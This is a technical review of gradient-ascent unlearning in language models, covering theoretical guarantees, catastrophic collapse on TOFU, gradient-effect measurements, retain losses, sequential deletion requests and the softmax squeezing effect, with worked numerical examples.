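Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with 14 data points at four locations, in which two of four identical points must be forgotten. Retraining without those two barely changes the classifier, which still gets 11 of the 12 remaining points right. When the method combines descent and ascent, the ascent on the two forgotten points cancels the descent on the two identical points that should stay. The best classifier for the points that still count gets only 10 of the 12 right, and it sits in a local minimum that ordinary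 training cannot leave.

They also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. For each method and setting, they compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones by how strongly the networks favoured the correct label for each image. Across many learning rates and run lengths, plain ascent and the combined method mostly either left the networks almost unchanged or broke them. For the images that most influenced the networks' predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning.

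Some runs of plain ascent appeared to forget ten random images without breaking the network, but finding those runs required choosing the learning rate and stopping time by comparison with the retrained networks. On another forget set, which held 0.2% of the data, some runs of the combined method made progress with about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

These experiments are good evidence that ascent is unreliable in such networks, but they do not establish that overlap is the cause, since the missing stopping point could explain much of the failure. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs do not rule out better results with more complex models. Shankar and colleagues overstate the paper when they cite it as proof that ascent fails in overparameterised networks and leaves internal representations largely intact, because the theorems cover much simpler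 models and the experiments compare outputs rather than internal representations. The evidence better supports the survey's broader conclusion that ascent starts a new path through the parameters instead of retracing the old one.

### A proof that one step can work

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step can succeed under certain conditions. Their networks sort inputs into two classes, and training changes only the first of the two layers. If training continues long enough after the network has fitted every example, its parameters approach a particular form:

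θ ≈ Σ_i c_i y_i ∇N(x_i; θ).

Here N is the network's output, y_i is the label (1 or −1) of example x_i, and c_i is a nonnegative weight. Each example contributes a separate term, made from a gradient at the final parameters. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's term, so a step of the right size removes it completely. The objection about the training path therefore doesn't apply in this special case, because the final parameters contain the information needed to undo an example's contribution.

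The step must also have little effect on the other examples, so the proof requires all the examples to be almost orthogonal to each other. For m examples of roughly unit length and n neurons, no two may have an inner product above ε/(4mn), where ε is at most 0.01. With ten examples and 100 neurons, the limit is at most 0.0000025. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 0.03, so even high-dimensional data can easily fail the condition. In an experiment with ten examples, steps much smaller or larger than the prescribed one gave worse results.

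"Successful unlearning" here means that the new parameters point in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution that long training on the retained data could reach. Melamed and colleagues describe this as necessary for matching a retrained model. It is not sufficient for a two-layer network, because there may be several such solutions and retraining might reach a different one. For linear classifiers the solution is unique, so their proof does show that ascent comes close to the retrained model. They also give a case with two clusters of data where the unlearned two-layer network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

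The positive and negative results are compatible. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study forgotten and retained examples that affect the same weights, while the result of Melamed and colleagues requires examples that barely interact.

### What this means for language models

Language models break most of the conditions for the positive result. Their training texts share words, grammar and facts, so they are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal. Pretraining usually ends with the loss well above zero, whereas the proof assumes that the model has fitted every example. Language models also have many layers, and Melamed and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem. Developers usually train these models in stages, so the dependence on order that Yu and colleagues found also matters. In practice, people take many ascent steps and choose the step size by trial and error. Ascent might still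 bring a language model close to a retrained one, but the reversal argument gives little reason to expect it.

The argument matters much less when the goal is only to stop a behaviour, because there is no retrained model to match. Making an answer far less likely than retraining would is then not in itself a mistake. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient against someone who can only prompt a model to try to extract copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they require equivalence to retraining, a stricter standard, because an attacker with access to the parameters may be able to recover knowledge that no longer appears in the model's output. Overlap remains a practical problem even for suppression, as He and Glass found with common words.

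## Why prolonged gradient ascent destroys a model's usefulness

A developer who wants to stop one kind of output still needs the rest of the model to work, but in catastrophic collapse the model quickly loses that general usefulness. Zhang and colleagues observed this in ten-pass runs on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. Utility fell to zero, while forget quality rose only briefly. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply even on questions about the real world, which were unrelated to TOFU's invented authors.

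A gradient ascent run is useful only briefly. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. Each step used 32 questions and the forget set has 40, so the peak came within five passes. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality fell to a very small value without first reaching the 0.05 threshold. The fall makes sense because a retrained model still gives plausible answers a reasonable probability, while a model that can no longer produce coherent language does not.

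Collapse can also happen in small models. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with 128 parameters on 1,200 artificial examples and then unlearned 200 of them. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the classifier's predictions on the forgotten examples very close to those of a retrained classifier. But its predictions on the retained examples kept moving away from the retrained classifier's, even though these examples came from a different region of the input space.

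Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearners Can Lie* that several methods related to gradient ascent cause similar damage, including strings of repeated, abnormal tokens and far fewer correct answers to general questions. They also found that a ruined model can look honest. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material, some of the damaged models chose it very often. The rate fell towards chance when they shuffled the options, so these models had mostly been choosing by position rather than by content.

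### A push that does not fade

Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. Ordinary training has the same factor, so its updates shrink as p rises. In ascent, p falls instead, so the gradient is small while the model still assigns the text high probability and largest after that probability has dropped close to zero.

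Di, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* that gradient ascent initially has little effect on data a classifier has memorised well, because the loss and its gradient are close to zero. This may help to explain why, in Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, ascent on 100 images left the error on those images at 0%.

The opposite problem appears later in the run, once p is small. The push then stays close to 1 even as p keeps falling, so each further step lowers the logit by roughly the same amount, and the loss, which has no upper limit, keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression with forgotten examples that barely overlap, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that plain ascent has no stationary point,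 meaning no parameter setting at which the gradient is zero and training would stop.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, explain the damage differently. They write the gradient of log p as (1/p)∇p and argue that the factor 1/p, which they call the "inverse confidence", turns even small side effects into extreme ones because it grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is consistent with a push that never exceeds 1, because the two accounts describe the same gradient in different coordinates. Under softmax, p changes with its logit at the rate p(1 − p), so the 1/p cancels and the gradient with respect to that logit is 1 − p.

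| Probability p | Inverse confidence 1/p | Change in p per unit of logit, p(1 − p) | Product, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Wang and colleagues are right that ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. But the growth of 1/p alone cannot make the gradient explode, because the factor it multiplies shrinks almost as fast. If the gradient with respect to the parameters becomes enormous, part of the cause must be how strongly the logits respond to the parameters.

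Most of these experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient that grows a hundredfold therefore does not make the steps a hundred times longer, and the slow start is less pronounced than the formula suggests. But AdamW does not stop the run, because the gradient keeps pushing the target's probability down.

### How the damage reaches other outputs

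Driving one text's probability to zero can harm a model's predictions on other texts because they share parameters. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, one to forget and one to keep. The logit of the right answer is a + b for the first question and a for the second, so both depend on a. The probability of each right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its logit. Both parameters start at 2. Continuous gradient ascent on the loss for the first question lowers a and b at the same rate, 1 − p, where p is the probability of that question's right answer.

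| Time | Push, 1 − p | Probability of forgotten answer | Probability of retained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 24.6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 28.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 31.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 33.3 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Little seems to happen for most of the run. Then, between times 28.8 and 31.3, the probability of the forgotten answer drops from 50% to 2%. Almost nothing is left to forget by then, but a keeps falling at full speed, which lowers the probability of the retained answer from 12% to 2% over the next two units of time.

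A language model's shared parameters encode grammar, common words and the tendency to answer in sentences. A small step of plain gradient ascent changes the loss on any other text by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of that text's gradient with the forget set's gradient. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, it is positive, and ascent on the forget set also raises the loss on the other text.

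Wang and colleagues turned this relation into a measure, the gradient effect or G-effect. For an unlearning objective L_u, which the program minimises, and a loss R measured on some dataset D,

G-effect = ∇R(D) · ∇L_u(forget set).

A negative G-effect means that the next step will tend to raise the loss on D. A good objective therefore has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on the retained data. Wang and colleagues calculated both G-effects at each of the roughly 60 steps they used to unlearn 5% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B.

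On the forget set, the G-effect fell from about zero to −3.5 × 10⁵. It was also negative on the retained data and followed almost the same curve, so the steps that removed the most knowledge of the invented authors also did the most damage to the knowledge meant to be kept. The damage was greatest between steps 20 and 40. Both values later returned to near zero, but the model did not recover, because the damage from each step accumulates.

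For gradient ascent, the two gradients on the forget set are exact opposites, so the G-effect is minus the square of the gradient's length. The figure of −3.5 × 10⁵ therefore implies a length of about 590 at its peak. The rise in the push explains a good part of this. If the push on every token grows from 0.01 to 1, the squared length grows 10,000-fold even if nothing else changes. The figure doesn't measure how much the loss rose in one step, because AdamW rescales the gradient and Wang and colleagues also capped its length at 1.

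The return towards zero is harder to explain because the push on forgotten tokens should stay near 1. Either most parameters had lost their influence on the logits, or the contributions of different tokens were cancelling out. The layer-by-layer results fit the first explanation. The G-effect was largest in the first third of the network and much smaller in the middle and deep layers, but it remained large to the end in the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer was simply scaling up its output, which would raise the loss further. They also conclude that ascent distorts general knowledge held in the early layers. This conclusion relies on earlier research about where models store knowledge, since the G-effect shows only where the gradients were large.

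Yin and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one example at a time, and the loss on retained data climbed into the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that guessed uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8 per token. Another unlearning method had already modified the model before this run, although it still reproduced most of the forget set. The speed of this increase is also hard to compare with the TOFU runs of Zhang and colleagues, who used larger batches and raised the learning rate gradually.

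In the same paper, Yin and colleagues measured how far gradient ascent overshoots by comparing the right token's probability with that of its strongest competitor at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. A retrained model typically gave the right token about 1/55 of the competitor's probability. After gradient ascent, the typical ratio was around 1 to 10³², and model utility was 0.000. This result comes from a single starting model, but the forgetting clearly went far beyond what retraining would produce.

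### How much a retain loss helps

Training on good examples during ascent supplies an opposing force. In the two-question example, suppose we add the loss on the retained question with weight λ. The forgotten question then pushes the parameter a down by 1 − p, while the retained question pushes it up by λ(1 − q), where q is the probability of the retained answer. The upward push is weak while the model answers the retained question well, so it can match the downward push only after some damage has occurred.

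With λ = 2, q settles at 0.5, well below its starting value of 0.88. With λ = 10, it settles at 0.9. With equal weights, it never settles and slowly falls towards zero. In all three cases b falls forever, because the retained question does not depend on b and so the retain loss does not constrain it. If a third behaviour depended on b and had no examples in the retain set, the retain loss would not protect it.

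Zhang and colleagues gave ascent and the retain loss equal weight in their TOFU runs. Forget quality on the 1% task still peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, as it did without the retain loss. In the small classifier, predictions on the retained examples also kept diverging.

Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent with a KL penalty over five passes through the forget set. On the 1% task, Llama-2-7B's utility fell only from 0.635 to 0.538, and forget quality passed the 0.05 threshold. Utility was 0.0000 on the 5% and 10% tasks. The smaller Phi-1.5 showed the same pattern, with a utility of 0.380 on the 1% task and zero on the others.

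These tasks differ in the number of training steps as well as the size of the forget set. Five passes through 200 questions took about 60 steps, so five passes through 40 questions would take about 15, and through 400 about 125. The run on the 1% task therefore ended before the steps where Wang and colleagues saw the worst damage on the 5% task. The penalty may have looked adequate on the 1% task mainly because the run was short. Even so, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce the retained authors' answers. Its extraction strength on them, a score for how little prompting it needs to complete a text exactly, fell from 0.83 to 0.43.

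Model size can also change the outcome. Yin and colleagues tested gradient difference, which combines ascent with a retain loss, on the 10% task. Utility was 0.315 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter one. None of the 13 methods scored above 0.15 on the larger model, so not all of the drop is due to ascent. But the next lowest score was 0.074, and the model trained with gradient difference had also lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

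Yin and colleagues explain why adding a retain loss does not guarantee stable training. The ascent gradient stays near full strength however far the target's probability falls, so the retain loss can stop the fall only if its own gradient grows large enough. They assume, rather than derive, that this happens when training stays stable. AdamW adds a further difficulty because it rescales the sum of the two gradients. If the ascent gradient is much larger than the retain gradient, it largely determines the step's direction.

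### Repeated requests

Deletion requests usually arrive one after another. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Phi-1.5 unlearn five groups of four TOFU authors in succession. They measured forgetting with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the true ones, and treated a score of about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. To measure utility, they used TOFU's score with an added test of general knowledge.

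| Requests completed | Overlap, ascent with retain loss | Utility | Overlap, ascent with KL penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 0.96 | 0.524 | at least 0.96 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.477 | 0.40 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.443 | 0.39 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.349 | 0.39 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.225 | 0.43 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.31 | 0.206 |

With the retain loss, unlearning removed too little on the first request and far too much on the last. The drop in utility also grew, from 0.03 on the second request to 0.14 on the fifth, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate over the requests to prevent collapse.

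Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two causes of the decline in usefulness over successive unlearning requests. Accumulative decline is the sum of the losses each request causes separately. Cascading degradation is the extra loss that arises because earlier requests have already weakened the model's memory of what later requests target. This can happen because gradient ascent pushes harder on an answer the less probable it already is. If the first request lowers the probability of an answer in the second from 0.95 to 0.60, the push on that answer starts at 0.40 instead of 0.05, eight times as strong, and the same number of steps moves the model much further. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression: when two forget sets are sufficiently similar, ascent on one makes later ascent on the other move the parameters further than it would have from the original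 model.

Their direct measurements of the effect used NPO, whose updates shrink as the target becomes unlikely, together with a retain loss. The probability the model assigned to the answers in later requests dropped well before it had to unlearn them. Unlearning the groups in sequence also reduced utility more than unlearning each group separately from the original model to a similar level of forgetting, and the gap widened with each request.

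Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found that splitting 128 passages into four successive groups caused almost no loss of accuracy. They drew their passages at random, whereas the TOFU author profiles share a format and a style of question, so unlearning one group of profiles is more likely to affect the next. Jang's group also stopped each run at a measured threshold. The Harry Potter books, like the TOFU profiles, are closely related. After Llama 2 unlearned three of the books in turn by ascent with a retain loss, its overlap score fell from 0.69 to 0.12 on retained text and from 0.76 to 0.20 on the general-knowledge test. With NPO and a retain loss, it scored zero on both.

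### Why the stopping point is hard to predict

Stopping early can help. Wang and colleagues found that when they controlled the extent of unlearning, even plain ascent could do more to remove the targeted data than to harm the rest. But the right time to stop is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues report that it varies greatly from case to case and follows no pattern they could discern.

The two-question example suggests one reason. If both parameters start at 2, the probability of the forgotten answer falls from 0.982 to 0.5 by time 28.8. If both start at 3, it falls from 0.9975 to 0.5 by time 204. The run takes about seven times as long, although few tests would detect the initial difference in memorisation. AdamW would narrow this gap, but a step count that suits one forget set may still leave another almost untouched or ruin the model.

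A forget set also contains tokens that the model knows to different degrees. Ascent may have been lowering the probability of some tokens at full strength for many steps before the model begins to forget the ones it knows best. Georgiev and colleagues saw a related problem in image classifiers, where individual images reached their target losses at different times.

Checking the model frequently is better than fixing the number of steps in advance, but it requires a suitable measure. Measuring forget quality requires a retrained model, which a developer with a real deletion request does not have. Zhang and colleagues had one and compared the methods at each one's best forget quality. Even so, no version of gradient ascent passed the 0.05 threshold on the 5% or 10% task. They tested the models on those tasks only once per pass, roughly every 6 or 12 steps, so they could have missed a brief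 peak like the one on the 1% task.

A developer could instead watch performance on retained data and stop when it begins to fall. This limits the damage but may end the run before the model has forgotten enough. In the two-question example, the probability of the retained answer has already dropped from 0.88 to 0.73 while that of the answer to be forgotten is still 0.88. When two outputs depend on the same parameters to this extent, the developer can't remove one and leave the other intact just by choosing when to stop.

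## Why pushing one output down can raise the likeliest other output

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of a chosen output without specifying which outputs should gain the probability it loses. An ascent step also raises the other logits, especially those of tokens the model already favours. This causes the squeezing effect, in which the likeliest output gains probability at the expense of most others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and derived it for a single softmax, where simple arithmetic gives every probability exactly.

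### How one step changes the logits

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. Its last layer holds a vector w_i for each token i in the vocabulary, and the token's logit z_i is the dot product of w_i and h. In this derivation, h stays fixed and training changes only the last layer, using one token in one context.

Let y be the target, the token that ascent should make less likely. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is h multiplied by the gradient for the logit z_i, which is p_i, or p_y − 1 for the target. An ascent step with learning rate η therefore gives

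new z_i = z_i + s·p_i for every token except y,

new z_y = z_y + s·p_y − s,

where s = η‖h‖² and ‖h‖² is the squared length of the feature vector. These equations are exact, because the logits depend linearly on the last layer's weights.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the last one is the target, and s is 1.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Ratio |
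|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | 0.62 |
| D (target) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.21 |

A's probability rises by 0.103, and only 0.008 of that comes from D. B and C lose the other 0.095 even though their logits rose, because A's logit rose much more. The entropy falls from 0.834 to 0.625 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

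Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains why the step favours A. D's probability can fall because its own logit drops or because the total that softmax divides by grows. A small rise in A's logit increases that total more than the same rise in any other logit. The step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it raises A's logit most. In the example, the log of D's probability falls by 1.55, of which 0.99 comes from D's own logit and 0.56 from the larger total.

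The effect builds up over repeated steps. A second step with s = 1 raises A's probability to 0.891, and a third raises it to 0.949. D supplies about 8% of A's gain in the first step and only 2% in the second, because D's probability is already close to zero by then.

### What the proof guarantees

Ren and Sutherland prove two results that hold for any starting distribution and any step size. The target's probability always falls, and the probability of the likeliest other token always rises. Their proof follows the ratio α_i of token i's new probability to its old one. From the definition of softmax,

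1/α_i = Σ_j p_j β_j, where β_j = exp(change in z_j − change in z_i).

The right-hand side is an average of the β values, weighted by the old probabilities. For the target, every other β is above 1, because the target's logit is the only one that falls. This makes the average greater than 1, so the target's probability falls. For the likeliest other token, no β is above 1, because no logit rises more than that token's, and the β for the target is below 1. This makes the average less than 1, so the token's probability rises. In the example, the average for A is 0.872, so A's probability grows by a factor of 1/0.872, or 1.15.

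Ren and Sutherland also say the lost probability is guaranteed to go "largely" to the most likely other token. Their proof does not establish this, and their analysis of a uniform distribution contradicts it, because when all tokens start out equally likely, all except the target gain the same amount.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) separately proves that, for small steps in reinforcement learning, the most likely alternative also gets the largest logit increase. That update acts on the target's probability instead of its log probability, so the whole update weakens as the target becomes less likely, unlike in plain gradient ascent.

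### When the other tokens lose

The proof doesn't cover tokens such as B and C, but the same equations determine whether they gain or lose probability. Let Z be the average of exp(change in logit), weighted by the old probabilities. A token other than the target gains probability if its old probability is above (ln Z)/s and loses probability if it is below. In the four-token example, this threshold is 0.563, so only A gains.

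For very small steps, the break-even value approaches

Σ_j p_j² − p_y.

In the example this is 0.538 − 0.01, or 0.528. B and C are far below it, so they lose probability. Reducing the learning rate makes each change smaller but does not reverse its direction.

The following table uses s = 1 and always pushes down the last token.

| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
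| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 | 0.08 |
| 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 | 0.356, 0.311, 0.254, 0.079 | 0.13 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.803, 0.139, 0.056, 0.002 | 0.56 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.991, 0.004, 0.004, 0.001 | 0.95 |

In the nearly uniform case, all three other tokens gain probability, and the most likely one gains the most. With a larger vocabulary, some tokens in a mildly uneven distribution can fall below the break-even value and lose probability. In the very peaked case, the top token gains only 0.02 because it had little left to gain, while the other two tokens that weren't pushed down lose 61% of their probability in one step. Looking only at the top token's rise would therefore greatly understate the squeeze.

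Ren and Sutherland also find that the squeeze tends to be worse when the distribution is peaked, the target is unlikely or the step is large, though none of these effects is guaranteed. Their argument for peaked distributions uses an approximation. If one token has nearly all the probability, the ratio for any token i other than the target is roughly exp(−s(p_top − p_i)), which is below 1 for every token except the top one.

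The break-even formula implies that when the likeliest non-target token has a probability a above about 0.62, every other token loses probability, whatever the step size. The break-even value is at least a² − p_y, and no remaining token can have a probability above 1 − a − p_y. Once a passes 0.618, a² is larger than 1 − a, so the remaining tokens are all below the break-even value. Pretrained language models often give one token this much probability, for example in the middle of a familiar phrase.

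Ren and Sutherland write that a less likely target makes the other tokens fall further and the top token rise more. If the starting distribution stays the same and only the target changes, the formula supports the claim about the other tokens but not the one about the top token.

| Target | Lost by the target | Lost by the other two tokens | Gained by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, at 0.09 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.129 |
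| D, at 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.103 |

A gains less probability when D is the target, but much more of its gain comes from tokens that the step was not supposed to affect. The probability those tokens lose is a better measure of squeezing than A's total gain.

There is some evidence for this trend in a full-sized language model. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems lowered the entropy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, when training used only negative updates on unlikely tokens. The drop in entropy is consistent with the softmax calculation, although the experiment trained a whole network over many steps.

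Memorised text usually starts out likely, and pushing down a likely output can increase entropy. Gradient ascent reaches the unlikely-target case only after it has made the text improbable. Continuing past that point removes very little more probability from the target but still moves probability among the other tokens.

Step size matters because s appears in an exponent. In the four-token example, s = 0.1 raises A to 0.712 and leaves the entropy at 0.812, while s = 3 raises A to 0.922 and cuts the entropy to 0.318. Larger steps also raise the break-even value, so fewer tokens can gain probability. Because s includes the squared length of the feature vector, the same learning rate can have a stronger effect in one context than in another. Ren and Sutherland do not treat every negative update as harmful, and they suggest the small learning rates common in preference training already limit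 the damage.

### The simulation with 50 classes

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect with a classifier that has 50 classes, a random feature vector of five numbers and random last-layer weights. Each test is one update with a learning rate of 0.5. An ordinary training step on class 21 raised the probability of that class and lowered the probabilities of all the others.

They then applied ascent to class 42. When every class started with a probability of about 0.02, the probability of class 42 fell sharply and the other classes gained equally. They also tried a peaked distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely, class 11 was the most likely, and class 42 had a probability of about 0.00001. There, one ascent step on class 42 greatly raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had been relatively likely.

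The simulation applies the same equations as the proof, so it illustrates the result but does not test it independently. The step was also large. If the five features came from a standard normal distribution, their squared length would average 5 and s would be about 2.5.

The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the longer feature vector may have made the effective step larger. They also argue that squeezing should matter in practice for language models, even at small learning rates, because their vocabularies exceed 50,000 tokens. The confidence of pretrained models is a better reason to expect the effect. Vocabulary size is weak support because it affects the equations only through how the probabilities are spread. When a model gives one token 97% probability, the squeezing is about equally strong whether the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens or 50,000.

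*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces all five cases and also attributes the effect to softmax rather than to large neural networks. For the unlikely target, however, it reports a change of only about 0.000003 and an update that effectively froze, whereas Ren and Sutherland saw a large increase in the top class. Both results can fit the equations, because a top class that already has almost all the probability can hardly rise further, even if the remaining classes lose most of their tiny shares.

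### When the features change too

Real unlearning usually updates the layers that produce the feature vector h as well as the last layer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analyse training on a preferred and a rejected answer in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they allow training to change h. They find that the tokens that gain most are those whose last-layer vectors align best with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so a token's starting probability is not enough to predict whether it will gain.

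The same applies to gradient ascent without a preferred answer. For a small step, changing the features adds

η w_i · (w̄ − w_y)

to the logit of token i, where w̄ is the average of all the last-layer vectors, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. A token whose vector resembles the target's therefore tends to be pushed down along with it.

This means the most likely other token is no longer guaranteed to rise. Suppose we push down "your" in the earlier example, where "all", "the" and "your" have logits 2, 1 and 0, with a feature vector of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1.

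| Token | Last-layer vector | Before | After, last layer only | After, features too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (2, 5) | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.612 |
| the | (1, 0) | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.338 |
| your (target) | (0, 5) | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.050 |

When only the last layer changes, the probability of "all" rises, as proved. When the features change too, it falls, because the vector for "all" has the same large second number as the vector for "your". Most of the probability moves to "the" instead.

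*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* acknowledges this limitation. It argues that features often change slowly during fine-tuning, which would make the simple model a reasonable approximation, but that the analysis becomes less certain when features change substantially. Long runs of gradient ascent may well change them that much. In the run that Wang and colleagues measured, the damaging gradients were largest in the first third of the network, well before the last layer.

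### When a positive example offsets the push

The derivation also assumes that the model receives no ordinary training step in the same context. Suppose an ascent step pushes token y down while an equally strong ordinary step pushes another token, v, up. The ascent step adds s·p_i to every logit i, and the ordinary step subtracts the same amount. These terms cancel, leaving only an increase of s in the logit of v and a decrease of s in the logit of y.

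In the four-token example, pushing D down and C up together with s = 1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.610, 0.174, 0.213 and 0.003. A falls from 0.70 to 0.610 instead of rising, and the entropy increases from 0.834 to 0.954. If the ordinary step is half as strong as the ascent step, half of the upward push on the likely tokens remains.

Razin and colleagues use this cancellation to criticise part of Ren and Sutherland's explanation of preference training. They prove that, with fixed features and one-token answers to a single prompt, the preferred answer can never become less likely, so squeezing in that setting cannot explain why preferred answers sometimes lose probability. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ greatly. They leave the interaction between the two to future work.

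Plain gradient ascent has no positive example to provide this cancellation. Gradient difference adds ordinary training, but usually on retained texts with different contexts. The refusal training that Yao and colleagues tried comes closer to providing it, because the refusal and the harmful answer follow the same prompt. The contexts still match only up to the first token where the answers differ.

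The thesis tests whether squeezing still occurs under paired training in a small model that predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary has 16 tokens, the features are fixed, and both the positive and the negative sequences are random tokens. Training on the positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter, but adding equally strong negative updates made them noticeably more peaked.

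The thesis presents this as evidence that squeezing can build up despite the positive examples, but random drift in the logits could also explain it. Positive training on random tokens pulls the predictions towards a uniform distribution. Equally strong negative updates on random tokens largely cancel that pull, so the logits drift at random, which also tends to produce peaked distributions. The experiment shows that pairing positive and negative updates does not guarantee a spread-out distribution, but it does not isolate squeezing as the cause.

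### Other contexts and other optimisers

All contexts use the same token vectors, so changing the last layer affects every context. If another context has the feature vector h′, the ascent step changes its logits by η(h · h′) times the original context's probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the target's probability. The step therefore pushes the other context's output towards tokens that were likely in the original context, which may not be the likeliest tokens in the other context.

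For example, suppose the four tokens have probabilities 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 in a second context, and the overlap between the feature vectors makes the logit changes half as large as in the first. The step that raised A from 0.70 to 0.803 in the first context now raises it from 0.30 to 0.363, while B, the likeliest token in the second context, falls from 0.60 to 0.566. If the two feature vectors are at right angles, the probabilities in the second context do not change.

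The equations also assume plain gradient steps, without AdamW's rescaling. On its first step, AdamW changes nearly every parameter by about the same amount. In the single-softmax model, this would raise the logits of all tokens except the target equally. Those tokens would gain probability in the same proportion, so B and C would no longer lose any to A. Later steps combine gradients from many contexts and earlier batches, so AdamW may weaken the squeeze without removing it. The proof therefore doesn't establish how strong the effect will be in a particular training run.

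## When a negative update widens the distribution instead

Despite the squeezing effect, gradient ascent can widen a model's output distribution when the target is the most likely token, as it often is in memorised text. The update then takes probability from the peak and can spread it over the alternatives.

### The condition for a small step

In the single-softmax model, an ascent step of size s adds s·p_i to every logit and then subtracts s from the target's. The entropy H changes with logit i at the rate −p_i(ln p_i + H). Multiplying each logit's change by this rate and adding the results gives, for a small step,

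change in H ≈ s·[p_y(ln p_y + H) − Σ_i p_i²(ln p_i + H)].

Entropy therefore rises when p_y(ln p_y + H) exceeds the sum and falls when it is smaller. The target's loss is −ln p_y, and H is the average loss over tokens drawn from the distribution, so ln p_y + H is positive only when the target's loss is below average.

For the distribution 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, H is 0.834 and the sum is 0.190.

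| Target | Probability | p_y(ln p_y + H) | Change in entropy per unit of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.334 | +0.144 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.155 | −0.345 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.142 | −0.332 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.038 | −0.228 |

Only pushing down A, the most likely token, widens the distribution. The distribution narrows fastest when the update pushes down B, the second most likely token, rather than D, the least likely.

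*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* proves two rules for small steps. Pushing down the most likely token never lowers entropy, and pushing down a token with a probability below Σp² never raises it. The proof of the second rule holds the distribution fixed and replaces p_y in the formula with a variable x. The expression in brackets is then convex in x. It is at or below zero at both x = 0 and x = Σp², so it can't be positive anywhere in between.

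If a token's probability is above Σp² but the token is not the most likely one, pushing it down can either raise or lower entropy. In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, so Σp² is about 0.391. Pushing down the 0.40 token lowers entropy slightly, even though 0.40 is above Σp².

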